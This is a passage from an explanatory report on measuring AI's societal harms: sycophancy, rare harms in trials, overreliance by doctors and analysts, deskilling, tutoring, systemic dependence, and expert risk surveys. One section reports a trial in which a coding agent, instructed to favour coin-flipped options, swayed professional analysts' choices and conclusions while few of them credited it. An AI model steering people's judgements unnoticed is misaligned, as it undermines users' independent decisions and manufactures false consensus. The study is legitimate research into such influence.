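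Results like these depend on who grades them. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), which covers romantic advice, human graders gave one set of Gemini 3 Flash's replies an average of 0.62 for excessive validation, while a language model gave them 0.98. Human graders also found that follow-up questions generally reduced validation but made the model more likely to side with the user's moral view. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model not to give in to users can also make it worse at changing its answer when they have a good reason.

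### The people whom trials leave out

About 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), but the trials described here mostly recruited adults. Evidence of serious harm to teenagers comes mainly from individual cases and lawsuits. The first-semester students in the University of British Columbia trial are the closest substitute, but they are older. A 13-year-old who learns about friendship from a chatbot that never gets annoyed might be affected quite differently.

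Lonely people could gain or lose the most from using chatbots. Nearly 1,000 older adults in a New York pilot reported less loneliness after using a chatbot, according to Osmonbekov. If the pilot had no control group, though, some of the improvement may have happened anyway, because people who join a programme at a low point often recover. Google DeepMind researchers quoted in TIME warn that loneliness can make people more vulnerable to manipulation by an AI designed to foster dependence. An average across all users could hide both effects.

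There is even less evidence about people with mental illness. Luettgau and colleagues chose to study a single short conversation in the general population partly for ethical and safety reasons, and neither AISI trial set out to recruit patients or people in crisis. The trials therefore tested relatively healthy people for a limited time under supervision, while the lawsuits describe people in crisis who talked to chatbots alone for months.

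### How an average can hide rare harm

If a warm chatbot caused a severe decline of 2 SD in the emotional health of 1 user in 1,000 and had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by 0.002 SD. The confidence interval in AISI's month-long trial extended 25 times as far, to 0.05 SD on either side of zero. Even if 1 user in 40 declined that badly, the average would fall by only 0.05 SD, which is at the edge of the interval. Small benefits to other users could offset that fall completely and hide the harm.

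Counting the people who get much worse is more informative than averaging outcomes. In AISI's advice trial, about 6% to 8% of participants in every group developed symptoms above a clinical threshold or got reliably worse. Because the control group had similar rates, the advice probably didn't cause most of those cases. But the control group had only about 250 people, so the trial could easily have missed an increase of 2 percentage points.

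The number of people $n$ that a trial needs in each of two equal groups is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

where $p_0$ is the share of people who suffer the harm without the chatbot and $p_1$ is the share who suffer it with the chatbot. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. In each row of the table, the chatbot harms one extra person in 1,000.

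| Cases per 1,000 without the chatbot | Cases per 1,000 with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7,800 |
| 1 | 2 | 23,500 |
| 70 | 71 | 1,030,000 |

The last row matches the rate of worsening symptoms in the advice trial. Depression and anxiety are so common that a trial would need about two million people to detect one extra case in 1,000. The French trial was by far the largest described here, but its groups of about 6,200 people each were too small even for the first row.

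Dropouts make rare harms even harder to detect. In AISI's month-long trial, 176 of the 1,996 people who began talking to the chatbot did not finish. A harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people would affect about two of these participants, and both could be among those who dropped out.

Trials of people at higher risk could be much smaller. If a chatbot seriously harmed 1 in 50 vulnerable people, and the harm never occurred otherwise, about 385 people in each group would be enough to detect the harm. But giving such people a product that might harm them would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead recruit people who already use a companion chatbot heavily, randomly assign half of them a version with extra protections, and have clinicians monitor everyone. If the protections cut the rate of serious harm from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100, the trial would need about 2,300 people in each group.

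## Overreliance: experiments, workplace studies and critical systems

Overreliance means accepting or depending on AI output when it is wrong, or when one's own judgement or skill is needed. It can cause three kinds of harm, which researchers have to measure differently. A person may accept a wrong answer, which researchers can count if they know the right one. A person may lose a skill, which shows only when they work without the AI. A whole sector may depend on one supplier or model, so that a single fault affects everyone in it at once.

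### How to measure reliance

Three quarters of the people in AISI's advice trial said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but a high rate does not prove overreliance, because much of the advice may have been good. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the usual research definition of overreliance, which covers accepting incorrect output and handing the AI a decision it should not make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related tendency, automation bias, in which people rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In aviation and monitoring work, people have acted on wrong advice from automated systems and overlooked problems the systems failed to flag.

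Reliance can change the result only when the person and the AI would give different answers. Researchers therefore need two rates:

- **Overreliance rate:** of the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person gave up the right answer.
- **Underreliance rate:** of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person failed to adopt the right answer.

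Someone who accepts everything has an overreliance rate of 100% and an underreliance rate of zero. Someone who ignores the AI has the reverse.

In an invented example, doctors read 1,000 scans and get 800 right on their own. An AI gets 900 of the same scans right and 100 wrong. The doctors then see the AI's answers and can change their own.

| Doctors' errors | On the 900 scans the AI gets right | On the 100 scans it gets wrong | Total |
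|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| With AI | 45 | 60 | 105 |

With the AI, the doctors' accuracy rose from 80% to 89.5%, but their errors tripled on the scans that the AI got wrong. They kept their own wrong answer in 45 of the 180 cases where the AI was right, an underreliance rate of 25%. When the AI was wrong, they gave up 40 of their 80 right answers, an overreliance rate of 50%.

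If every error does the same damage, total harm nearly halves. But suppose the AI tends to fail on rare, aggressive tumours. Once an error on those scans does more than about 3.4 times the damage of an ordinary error, patients as a group are worse off with the AI, even though it makes doctors more accurate.

Researchers can't calculate these rates from company usage logs unless they also determine the right answer and what the user would have decided without the AI. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations instead looked for signs of dependence in the text.

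### Doctors who see an AI's answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of reliance in 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

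In 48 cases, the doctor was right and the AI was wrong. The doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of them, an overreliance rate of 35%. Their underreliance rate was almost the same, at 36%. Doctors gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers came with convincing sources. Sources may look most convincing on questions where doctors are already unsure. The study also had no control group that reconsidered its answers without seeing the AI's. But all 110 corrected answers matched the AI's, so reconsidering alone probably explains little of the improvement.

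Randomised trials with doctors suggest that underreliance can be just as important. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them:

- In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with their usual resources, although GPT-4 did well alone.
- In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer.
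- In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI, whether it gave the first or the second opinion. The combination was still not clearly better than the AI alone.

If an AI outperforms the doctor using it, telling the doctor to be more sceptical may increase total errors, depending on which advice the doctor rejects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that people who reported more professional experience relied less on the AI, which protected them from bad advice but may also have led them to ignore good advice. Time pressure appeared to strengthen the AI's influence.

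AI advice can also make people less willing to leave a question unanswered. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using questions chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to AI almost never declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors reduced the effect but did not remove it. The experiments did not test professionals, and because the advice was always wrong, they do not show the net effect of ordinary use. But they suggest that a workplace should record how often staff ask for help or leave a question open, as well as how often they make mistakes.

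### How an AI agent can influence experts

Many professional decisions have no single right answer, so researchers can't calculate an overreliance rate for them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured influence instead. They asked 50 professional analysts to analyze data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. The analysts had to assess whether an advisory service had made farms more productive and recommend whether to expand or end it.

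The task included four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each decision, the researchers flipped a virtual coin to choose which option the agent would favour, and did not tell the analysts. The agent had to argue honestly and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

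The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An option's share therefore rose from about 14% when the agent argued against it to 86% when the agent argued for it. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could have been chance. But the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent that influences how someone does an analysis can therefore influence its conclusion without arguing for it directly. The 82% result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

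More than half the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence, which is a problem for surveys of reliance at work. The 15% figure is weaker evidence that the analysts were unaware of the influence, because people justifying a statistical method usually give reasons for it rather than say who suggested it.

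The trial probably overstates how much an ordinary agent would influence analysts, because the researchers told this agent to take a side and the analysts, though they knew the statistical methods, were new to the subject. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so the agent may often have given them a view where they had none, rather than changing one they held. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

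However, an agent without instructions to take a side still favors some options. In a separate check, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If 100 research teams used it, most might make the same choices, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation. The researchers warn about this false consensus, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

The same article reports that 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious errors in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to work without AI, so other differences between the groups may explain part of that gap. But the agent may well have made the analyses more reliable while also largely determining their conclusions.

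### Whether doctors lost skill in colonoscopy

The best-known study of lost skill, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The AI is a single-purpose system, not a frontier model, so the study provides only indirect evidence about chatbots.

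After the centres introduced the AI, it was on for some dates and off for others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to allow for doctors getting used to the AI. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

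The comparison is between two periods, so switching the AI on and off by date does not make it a randomised test of lost skill. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but a larger share were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, says seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients could still explain it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning to the UK's Science Media Centre, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

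Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any ability. The severity is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, barely changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after, but they are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate change.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

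| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed detectably before and after AI. The experienced doctors, the closest match to the Polish group, had 0.93 times their earlier odds of finding a polyp (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval does not include the Polish study's estimate of 0.69.

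The two results may still be compatible. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which a less careful doctor might be most likely to miss. The Norwegian doctors also went through the three periods in a fixed order, so other changes over time could have hidden a loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

AI may even help trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better quality measures in the later work of people who had trained with AI, but it used past records from only six doctors. A stronger test of whether using AI erodes doctors' skills would randomly assign clinics to introduce it now or a year later, and compare how well their doctors perform without it.

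### Why three tutoring trials disagree

Students may rely on AI before they have acquired a skill in the first place. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 reached very different results:

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026).
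- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Khan Academy's online lessons with an AI tutor produced small gains, similar to those from the lessons without one. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found that students seldom used the tutor.
- At a US university, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course, as Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*. The trial covered 30 instructors.

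In a ranking of 100 students, an average student would move from the middle to about 40th place with the Sierra Leone gain, and to about 64th with the university loss.

Supervision could plausibly explain much of the difference. A teacher can make students attempt a problem before they see the answer, while a university student working alone may use a tutor to finish an assignment without learning the method. The Tennessee result is weak evidence about either possibility because students barely used the tutor. A small average effect in that trial is compatible with a large benefit or harm to the few who used it often.

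The trials also differed in the students' ages, the subjects, the products and the outcomes measured, and each difference could have affected the results. A maths test and a final course grade, for example, may measure different things. The results also depend on what students would have done without the chatbot, which may help more where teachers have little time for each pupil. To isolate the effect of supervision, researchers could randomly assign students to use an AI tutor under teachers' guidance, use the same tutor freely or have no access to it, then test everyone without AI some weeks later.

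In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained the most. An AI tutor can therefore raise the average while leaving weaker students further behind, even if it harms nobody directly.

### How organisations check reliance

UK government communicators use a generative AI tool called Assist in more than 200 public bodies. The profession's central team developed *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (UK Government Communications, 2025) while introducing Assist. The toolkit is meant to find problems that arise from ordinary behaviour at work. In one of its invented examples, a manager uses AI to score job applications and has to check the scores, but accepts them all because they sound plausible and the organisation supplied the tool.

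The toolkit sorts risks into six categories:

1. Poor checking of output
2. Use of a tool for tasks it does badly
3. Emotional reactions and the signals that adopting AI sends to staff
4. Disruption to how people work
5. Ethics
6. Loss of human contact and overreliance on technical solutions

Each category has questions for a working group to discuss before a problem occurs, such as whether staff know enough about the subject to recognise a wrong answer, whether they have time to check it, and whether they could lose skills the organisation would need if the tool became unavailable. The group then ranks the risks, records them in a register, plans responses and reviews the results.

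UK Government Communications warns that having a person approve AI output is not enough, because that person may lack the time, expertise or authority to challenge it. This fits the medical and analytical studies, in which people had full control over the final answer but the AI still influenced it.

The questions identify where overreliance is likely, but an organisation needs a test to measure how often it happens. A manager could mix outputs with known errors into normal work, with safeguards to stop the errors from reaching the public. If staff approved 60 of 200 planted errors, the acceptance rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 36%. The manager should also plant correct outputs and count how many of them staff reject, because otherwise an employee who rejected everything would appear to perform perfectly. As a related check, the toolkit recommends regularly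 comparing AI-assisted decisions with decisions that people make alone.

### Evidence from finance, energy and public services

Dependence on one supplier can be dangerous even if every organisation uses AI sensibly. Suppose 100 firms each use a different AI system, and each system fails on 1 day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more firms fail on the same day is less than 1 in 10 million. If all 100 firms use the same system, the average number of failures stays the same, but all 100 firms fail together about once every three years. Measuring the failure rate of any one firm would give the same result in both cases.

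In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. The outage is evidence about the risk of many organizations relying on the same supplier, but AI did not cause it, so it is not evidence about how AI models behave.

Surveys give some idea of exposure in finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of responding firms were using AI. Only 2% of reported uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Three companies accounted for 44% of the outside model providers firms named. These figures are two years old, and AISI's tracking of agents' tools suggests that autonomous use has grown since.

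The evidence that AI agents could destabilise markets consists mainly of reasoned scenarios rather than observed crashes. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described several in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). If many firms use similar models, they may sell the same assets at the same time and make a fall in prices worse. A trading model might also learn that it profits from market stress and act in ways that make stress more likely.

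Simulations can test parts of those scenarios. Hansen and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, gave language models a trading task from earlier experiments on herding, in which people copy other traders and ignore their own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), they report that the models copied others less than people had, though they could be led to herd when told to maximise profit. The experiment weakens the claim that AI agents will always herd, but the models weren't trading real money in a market full of other agents. Agents built on the same model could also make the same mistake without copying one another.

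The evidence is thinner for energy and other physical infrastructure. AISI's page *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects that received grants of up to £200,000 each. They include work by the Health and Safety Executive on AI in high-hazard industries, a University of Leeds project on how AI agents compete and cooperate in telecoms networks, and research into how automation affects operators' skills. None of the project titles mentions power grids, and the page describes planned research, not results. To measure dependence in these sectors, a regulator would need to know which essential services use the same model, what decisions it makes, and how long each service could run safely without it.

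There is more evidence from actual decisions in public services, though much of it concerns older, simpler algorithms. UK Government Communications cites research in which judges reviewed an algorithm's bail recommendations and most of their overrides introduced more bias. This raises a concern about human oversight, but it is not an example of overreliance because the judges did harm by rejecting the algorithm's advice. A public body that treated overrides as proof of careful checking would have missed the added bias.

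## Expert judgement and national indicators of vulnerability

Researchers can't calculate how often AI agents crash markets or shut down power grids if they have no cases to count. They can instead ask experts how likely such harms are, or use national statistics to estimate how well a country would withstand them. They can also rank the harms that appear in incident records without estimating how often they occur. All three methods produce numbers that depend heavily on how the researchers set up the exercise.

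### How the Delphi study worked

A Delphi survey keeps its experts anonymous, which makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the rest. Sharing the experts' written reasons before they revise their answers can clear up misunderstandings about the questions.

Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts considered 24 risks, from fraud and overreliance to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about and made two forecasts for the next five years. One forecast assumed "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new protections against AI risks, and the other assumed "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

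For each forecast, the expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity. An expert who gave 10 points to "catastrophic" saw a 10% chance that the harm would reach that level. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Injury and death | Financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | A brief, local power cut |
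| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | A city-wide power cut |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Hospitals unable to function |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | A nationwide internet blackout |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Several countries without power |

The levels are so broad that a fraud costing $150 million and a disaster killing 900,000 people are both "severe". A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test and left a gap below it.

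### What the experts expected

Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities (such as skill at deception or hacking), competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. All five scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little.

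The experts expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Their estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for some of the risks where it had started highest.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
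| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%. These figures do not show that any particular measure works, because the researchers kept their description of the mitigations short to avoid steering the answers, and each expert may have imagined different policies. One expert also wondered how much of a drop of 5 or 10 points reflected a preference for round numbers.

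The experts rated 14 sectors and judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. The information sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data processing. The experts rated finance highly vulnerable to fraud and scams, and health care highly vulnerable to overreliance, discrimination and loss of privacy.

They also rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven groups of people and organisations. AI users, and people affected by others' use of AI, scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability to nearly every risk. For responsibility, affected people mostly scored 2 or 3, while developers of general-purpose models and the bodies that govern AI scored 4 or 5.

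This mismatch is normal in safety. Passengers die in plane crashes, but manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing crashes. The finding also follows partly from the study's definitions, since one group consists of those whom AI decisions affect indirectly. More usefully, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit, so voluntary action is not enough.

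Some experts disagreed about who should act. One compared developers of general-purpose models to knife makers, who can't prevent stabbings without making their knives useless. Another said call centres, not chatbot makers, should look after the workers chatbots replace. More data won't settle these disagreements, because they are about people's obligations to one another.

### Who was on the panel and how feedback may have changed their answers

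The researchers recruited experts through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Panel members needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people invited through trackable channels, 163 (20%) completed the survey. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to accept, and each expert rated the subjects they had chosen to specialise in. Of the experts who gave a region, 79% came from Europe or North America.

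Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give much higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. They chose specialists anyway because telling 24 technical risks apart requires detailed knowledge.

Between rounds, the experts saw charts of one another's ratings and the written comments, and the next questionnaire was pre-filled with their earlier answers. Experts whose ratings converged may have learned something, or they may have doubted themselves when they saw they were outliers. To separate these effects, researchers could ask a randomly chosen part of the panel to reconsider without seeing anyone else's answers.

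Even after three rounds, agreement was uneven. For vulnerability, the study's main test of consensus was whether at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median (middle) answer. The panel passed this test in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The "extremely vulnerable" ratings are therefore better supported than those in the middle of the scale.

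### How widely the experts disagreed about catastrophe

An average can hide very different answers. About 120 experts rated dangerous capabilities, and their average was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. With that many people, an interval this wide implies a standard deviation of roughly 27 percentage points among individual answers. Since no answer can be below zero, many experts must have answered well below the average and some far above it. If two thirds of a panel said 5% and one third said 55%, the average would be about 22%, even though nobody gave that answer.

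Some of the disagreement probably came from the wording of the question. According to MIT FutureTech, which led the study with the University of Queensland, experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk over five years. An expert could take that to mean one disaster or the total of many small losses. One expert treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years, and concluded that AI scams had already passed that level. Someone who imagined a single scam costing $100 billion would have put the chance near zero.

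Ratings also depend on whether an expert counts all harm or only the harm that AI adds. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion in internet crime losses for 2025. At the same rate, losses would exceed $100 billion over five years, which is catastrophic on the study's scale. The complaints that the FBI labelled as AI-related came to $893 million, which would be less than $5 billion over five years and rated severe. Another expert objected that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole had gained.

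When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to rate it at the highest level that applied to any of them. A risk could be rated "catastrophic" for any of ten kinds of harm, but psychological harm was not one of them. Emotional dependence, which the study includes under overreliance, could therefore score highly only if it led to another harm, such as suicide. This may help to explain why overreliance ranked 20th for severity but 8th when the experts named the three risks that concerned them most. The severity ranking is a poor reason to give emotional dependence a low priority.

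### Why events may never show whether the experts were right

A 10% forecast is compatible with a catastrophe happening or not happening. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of avoiding one would be about 15%, so five years without a catastrophe would be some evidence that the experts had been too pessimistic. But the risks overlap. An AI-designed weapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The more the risks overlap, the more likely five years without a catastrophe becomes, and the less we could learn from it about the forecasts. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer a high chance from the separate figures.

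They also say that the experts' estimates broadly match those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". By that standard, estimates of 10% and 1% match, but a government might respond very differently to them. Researchers could check the experts' accuracy sooner by asking them to forecast things that someone already counts, such as next year's AI-related fraud complaints. Repeated bad forecasts would be a reason to give an expert's other estimates less weight, though good ones would not prove that the expert can foresee catastrophes.

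### How to assess a country

Gandhi and colleagues use national statistics in their Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which covers a country's vulnerability, its ability to cope with a shock and its ability to adapt over the longer term. They tried it on two risks, AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI-assisted chemical and biological attacks. An analyst could apply the same method to AI-enabled fraud in four steps:

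1. **Choose the risk.** A narrow choice works best, such as scams in which AI helps to trick someone into sending money.
2. **Choose indicators.** These are measurable proxies for each part of the framework.
3. **Collect national data.** Sources include official statistics, international indices and questionnaires for officials or specialists.
4. **Interpret the results.** The analyst compares them with a target or with other countries and looks for weaknesses that a government could fix.

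For fraud, plausible indicators might include:

| Part | Possible indicators |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of adults who bank online; share of people over 75 who live alone |
| Coping capacity | Hours a bank takes to freeze a suspicious payment; share of stolen money it recovers |
| Adaptive capacity | Rules that make phone companies block faked numbers; programmes that teach people to recognise AI scams |

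Indicators of vulnerability are hard to choose. Use of online banking could measure exposure rather than vulnerability. The number of past frauds is problematic because fraud is the outcome that the assessment should help to predict, and because the count also rises when victims become more willing to report fraud.

Gandhi and colleagues face this problem because they count past cyberattacks as a sign of vulnerability. In their trial on Australia, 30.5% of businesses with at least 10 employees had experienced an attack, compared with an average of 19.5% across OECD countries. Australia's rate may be higher because its businesses are easier to attack, more attractive to criminals or better at noticing attacks.

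Other Australian figures conflicted. The country had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6, yet an international index ranked its healthcare capacity fifth in the world. Another index put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, although only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Some of the data were several years old.

Gandhi and colleagues did not combine the figures into a score. They had no target level and no comparable data from other countries, so they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough. But they found specific gaps, such as no requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A list of such gaps may be more useful to a government than a ranking.

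### How weights can reverse a ranking

Anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much each part of the framework counts. In this invented example, two countries have scores for fraud from 0 to 100. Higher is always better, so a country with low vulnerability gets a high vulnerability score.

| | Vulnerability | Coping | Adaptive | Equal weights | Half the weight on vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
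| Country A | 80 | 40 | 50 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| Country B | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60.0 | 57.5 |

Country B ranks ahead of Country A when vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity count equally. With the same data, Country A ranks ahead when vulnerability counts for half and the other two parts for a quarter each. If those two always split the remaining weight equally, the ranking reverses once vulnerability counts for more than 40%.

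Averaging also lets a strength in one part cancel a weakness in another. Country A's favourable background conditions do not help a victim whose bank takes a week to freeze a payment. Analysts can reduce these problems by publishing the three scores separately and stating the range of weights over which a ranking stays the same.

Fraud would be a good test of the whole approach because countries already record losses from it. If the index works, countries with better scores should lose less money per person, after allowing for differences in reporting. The comparison would also give some evidence about the right weights. An index for AI failures that shut down power grids could not be checked this way until several countries had suffered such failures.

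A national score can also hide a small group, such as isolated older people, that bears most of the losses. Gandhi and colleagues say analysts could adapt the framework to regions, cities or sectors, but finding such a group would still require data on individuals. The researchers also want affected communities to help decide which risks matter.

### How AI Harmonics ranks recorded harms

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) set out to rank kinds of harm without giving each case an exact severity score. They used 816 expert annotations of cases in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation recorded the kind of harm and the group it affected.

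The researchers then ranked nine affected groups by severity, from artists and content creators at the bottom to the general public at the top. The rank depends only on which group is affected, so a death and a minor inconvenience rank the same if they affect the same group.

Their measure adapts the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe income inequality. A Gini of 0 means everyone has the same income, and a value near 1 means one person has nearly all of it. To calculate it, economists rank people from poorest to richest and draw a curve showing the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on. The Gini is 1 minus twice the area under the curve.

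This calculation needs amounts, but a severity order provides only ranks. Someone can believe that rank 4 is worse than rank 2 without believing that it is twice as bad. Vei and colleagues therefore plotted the ranks themselves and used the area under the new curve as their score, which they call AIH. The area simplifies to

$$\text{AIH} = \frac{\bar{R} - 0.5}{M}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average rank of the affected groups across all recorded cases and $M$ is the number of groups. Vei and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how concentrated harm is, but the formula shows that it measures how high up the severity order the harm falls. An invented example with 100 cases and four groups shows the difference.

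| Cases in each group, from lowest rank to highest | Gini of the case counts | AIH |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 10, 10, 10, 70 | 0.45 | 0.725 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.45 | 0.275 |

The last two rows are equally concentrated, but their AIH scores are far apart.

Political and economic harms had the highest score in the real data, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73. Financial and business harms had the lowest, at 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need urgent attention. But political harms score highest because they mostly affect the groups the researchers ranked highest. Vulnerable groups rank only seventh out of nine, below the government and the general public, so a harm that fell entirely on vulnerable people would score 0.72.

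Vei and colleagues call their order illustrative and let users choose another. Reversing it would turn the 0.85 for political harms into 0.15. When they made up to five random swaps in the order, the ranking of harms barely changed, but this shows only that the ranking withstands small disagreements about the order.

The score is also biased because incident records over-represent events that attract publicity. Suppose a harm has 50 cases in the top-ranked of nine groups and 50 in the bottom-ranked group, so the true score is 0.50. If the database records every case in the top group but only one in five in the bottom group, the score rises to about 0.80. The score also ignores the total number of cases because it uses only each group's share of them, so 10 cases and 10,000 cases can get the same score.

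Vei and colleagues tested the effect of missing data by deleting up to 80% of the annotations at random, and the highest and lowest categories stayed the same. Random deletion shows the effect of having less data, but journalists don't miss cases at random. In the invented example, deleting half the recorded cases at random would still leave an average score of about 0.80.

The method can also use databases that rate the severity of each incident directly, such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker. That would remove the need to rank groups of people and would give a death more weight than an inconvenience. To correct the reporting bias, researchers would still need an independent estimate of how many cases of each kind never reach the database.

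## Mitigations and the evidence that they work

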